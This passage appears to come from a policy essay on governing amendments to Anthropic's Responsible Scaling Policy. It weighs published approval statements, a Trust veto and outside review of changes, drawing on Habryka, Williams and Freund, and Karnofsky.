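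Approvers could also explain their decisions. A critic in *Habryka's Shortform Feed* told Anthropic that it took credit for the Trust without publishing enough to show that the Trust was effective. The board and trustees could publish a short statement with each amendment, giving the date of the vote, the result and the trustees' advice. METR's original 2023 proposal for safety frameworks included a narrower duty. A company that went ahead because its competitors were reckless would have to be open about this with its employees, board and state authorities.

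Such statements could help explain changes when the company gives no reason for them. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations, without explanation. They guess that Anthropic no longer thought these risks were likely to cause a catastrophe, which the directors could have confirmed in a sentence.

Directors might speak less freely if they expected to publish their reasons, and lawyers might make the statements too vague to be useful, especially now that Anthropic is a listed company. Publishing only the date, the vote count and whether the trustees objected would avoid much of these problems. The trustees' commentary in Anthropic's yearly Public Benefit Report would be a convenient place to list the amendments they advised on.

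A veto for the Trust would be a much bigger change, because it would let the trustees stop a loosening that both management and the board wanted. But Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had thought people would treat later loosening as dishonourable. A veto could similarly encourage companies to promise less from the start. That may still be better if they keep those modest promises and would have dropped more ambitious ones once they became burdensome.

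A company that rejects a veto can at least be clear about the freedom it is keeping. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka suggested that Anthropic should have told readers to treat its earlier policy as an internal one, published for transparency, with no promise about how the company would follow it in future. This would have been less reassuring, but it would have given people deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it a more accurate picture.

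Outsiders could also review amendments before they take effect. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could help create a market for independent reviewers by committing to work with them.

Karnofsky's objections to requiring outside review of Risk Reports sooner also apply here. An outside reviewer would gain access to sensitive information and considerable public credibility, and Anthropic would have little recourse if the reviewer judged it unfairly. Reviewers without conflicts of interest are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best suited to the job.

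Secrecy is less of a concern for amendments than for Risk Reports, because a reviewer can often see what a change would allow by comparing the old and new wording, both of which the company intends to publish. For some changes, a reviewer would need more information. To judge the insider exclusion in version 2.2, for instance, a reviewer would need to know roughly how many employees could access the model weights. Anthropic could disclose that in confidence without sharing its other secrets.
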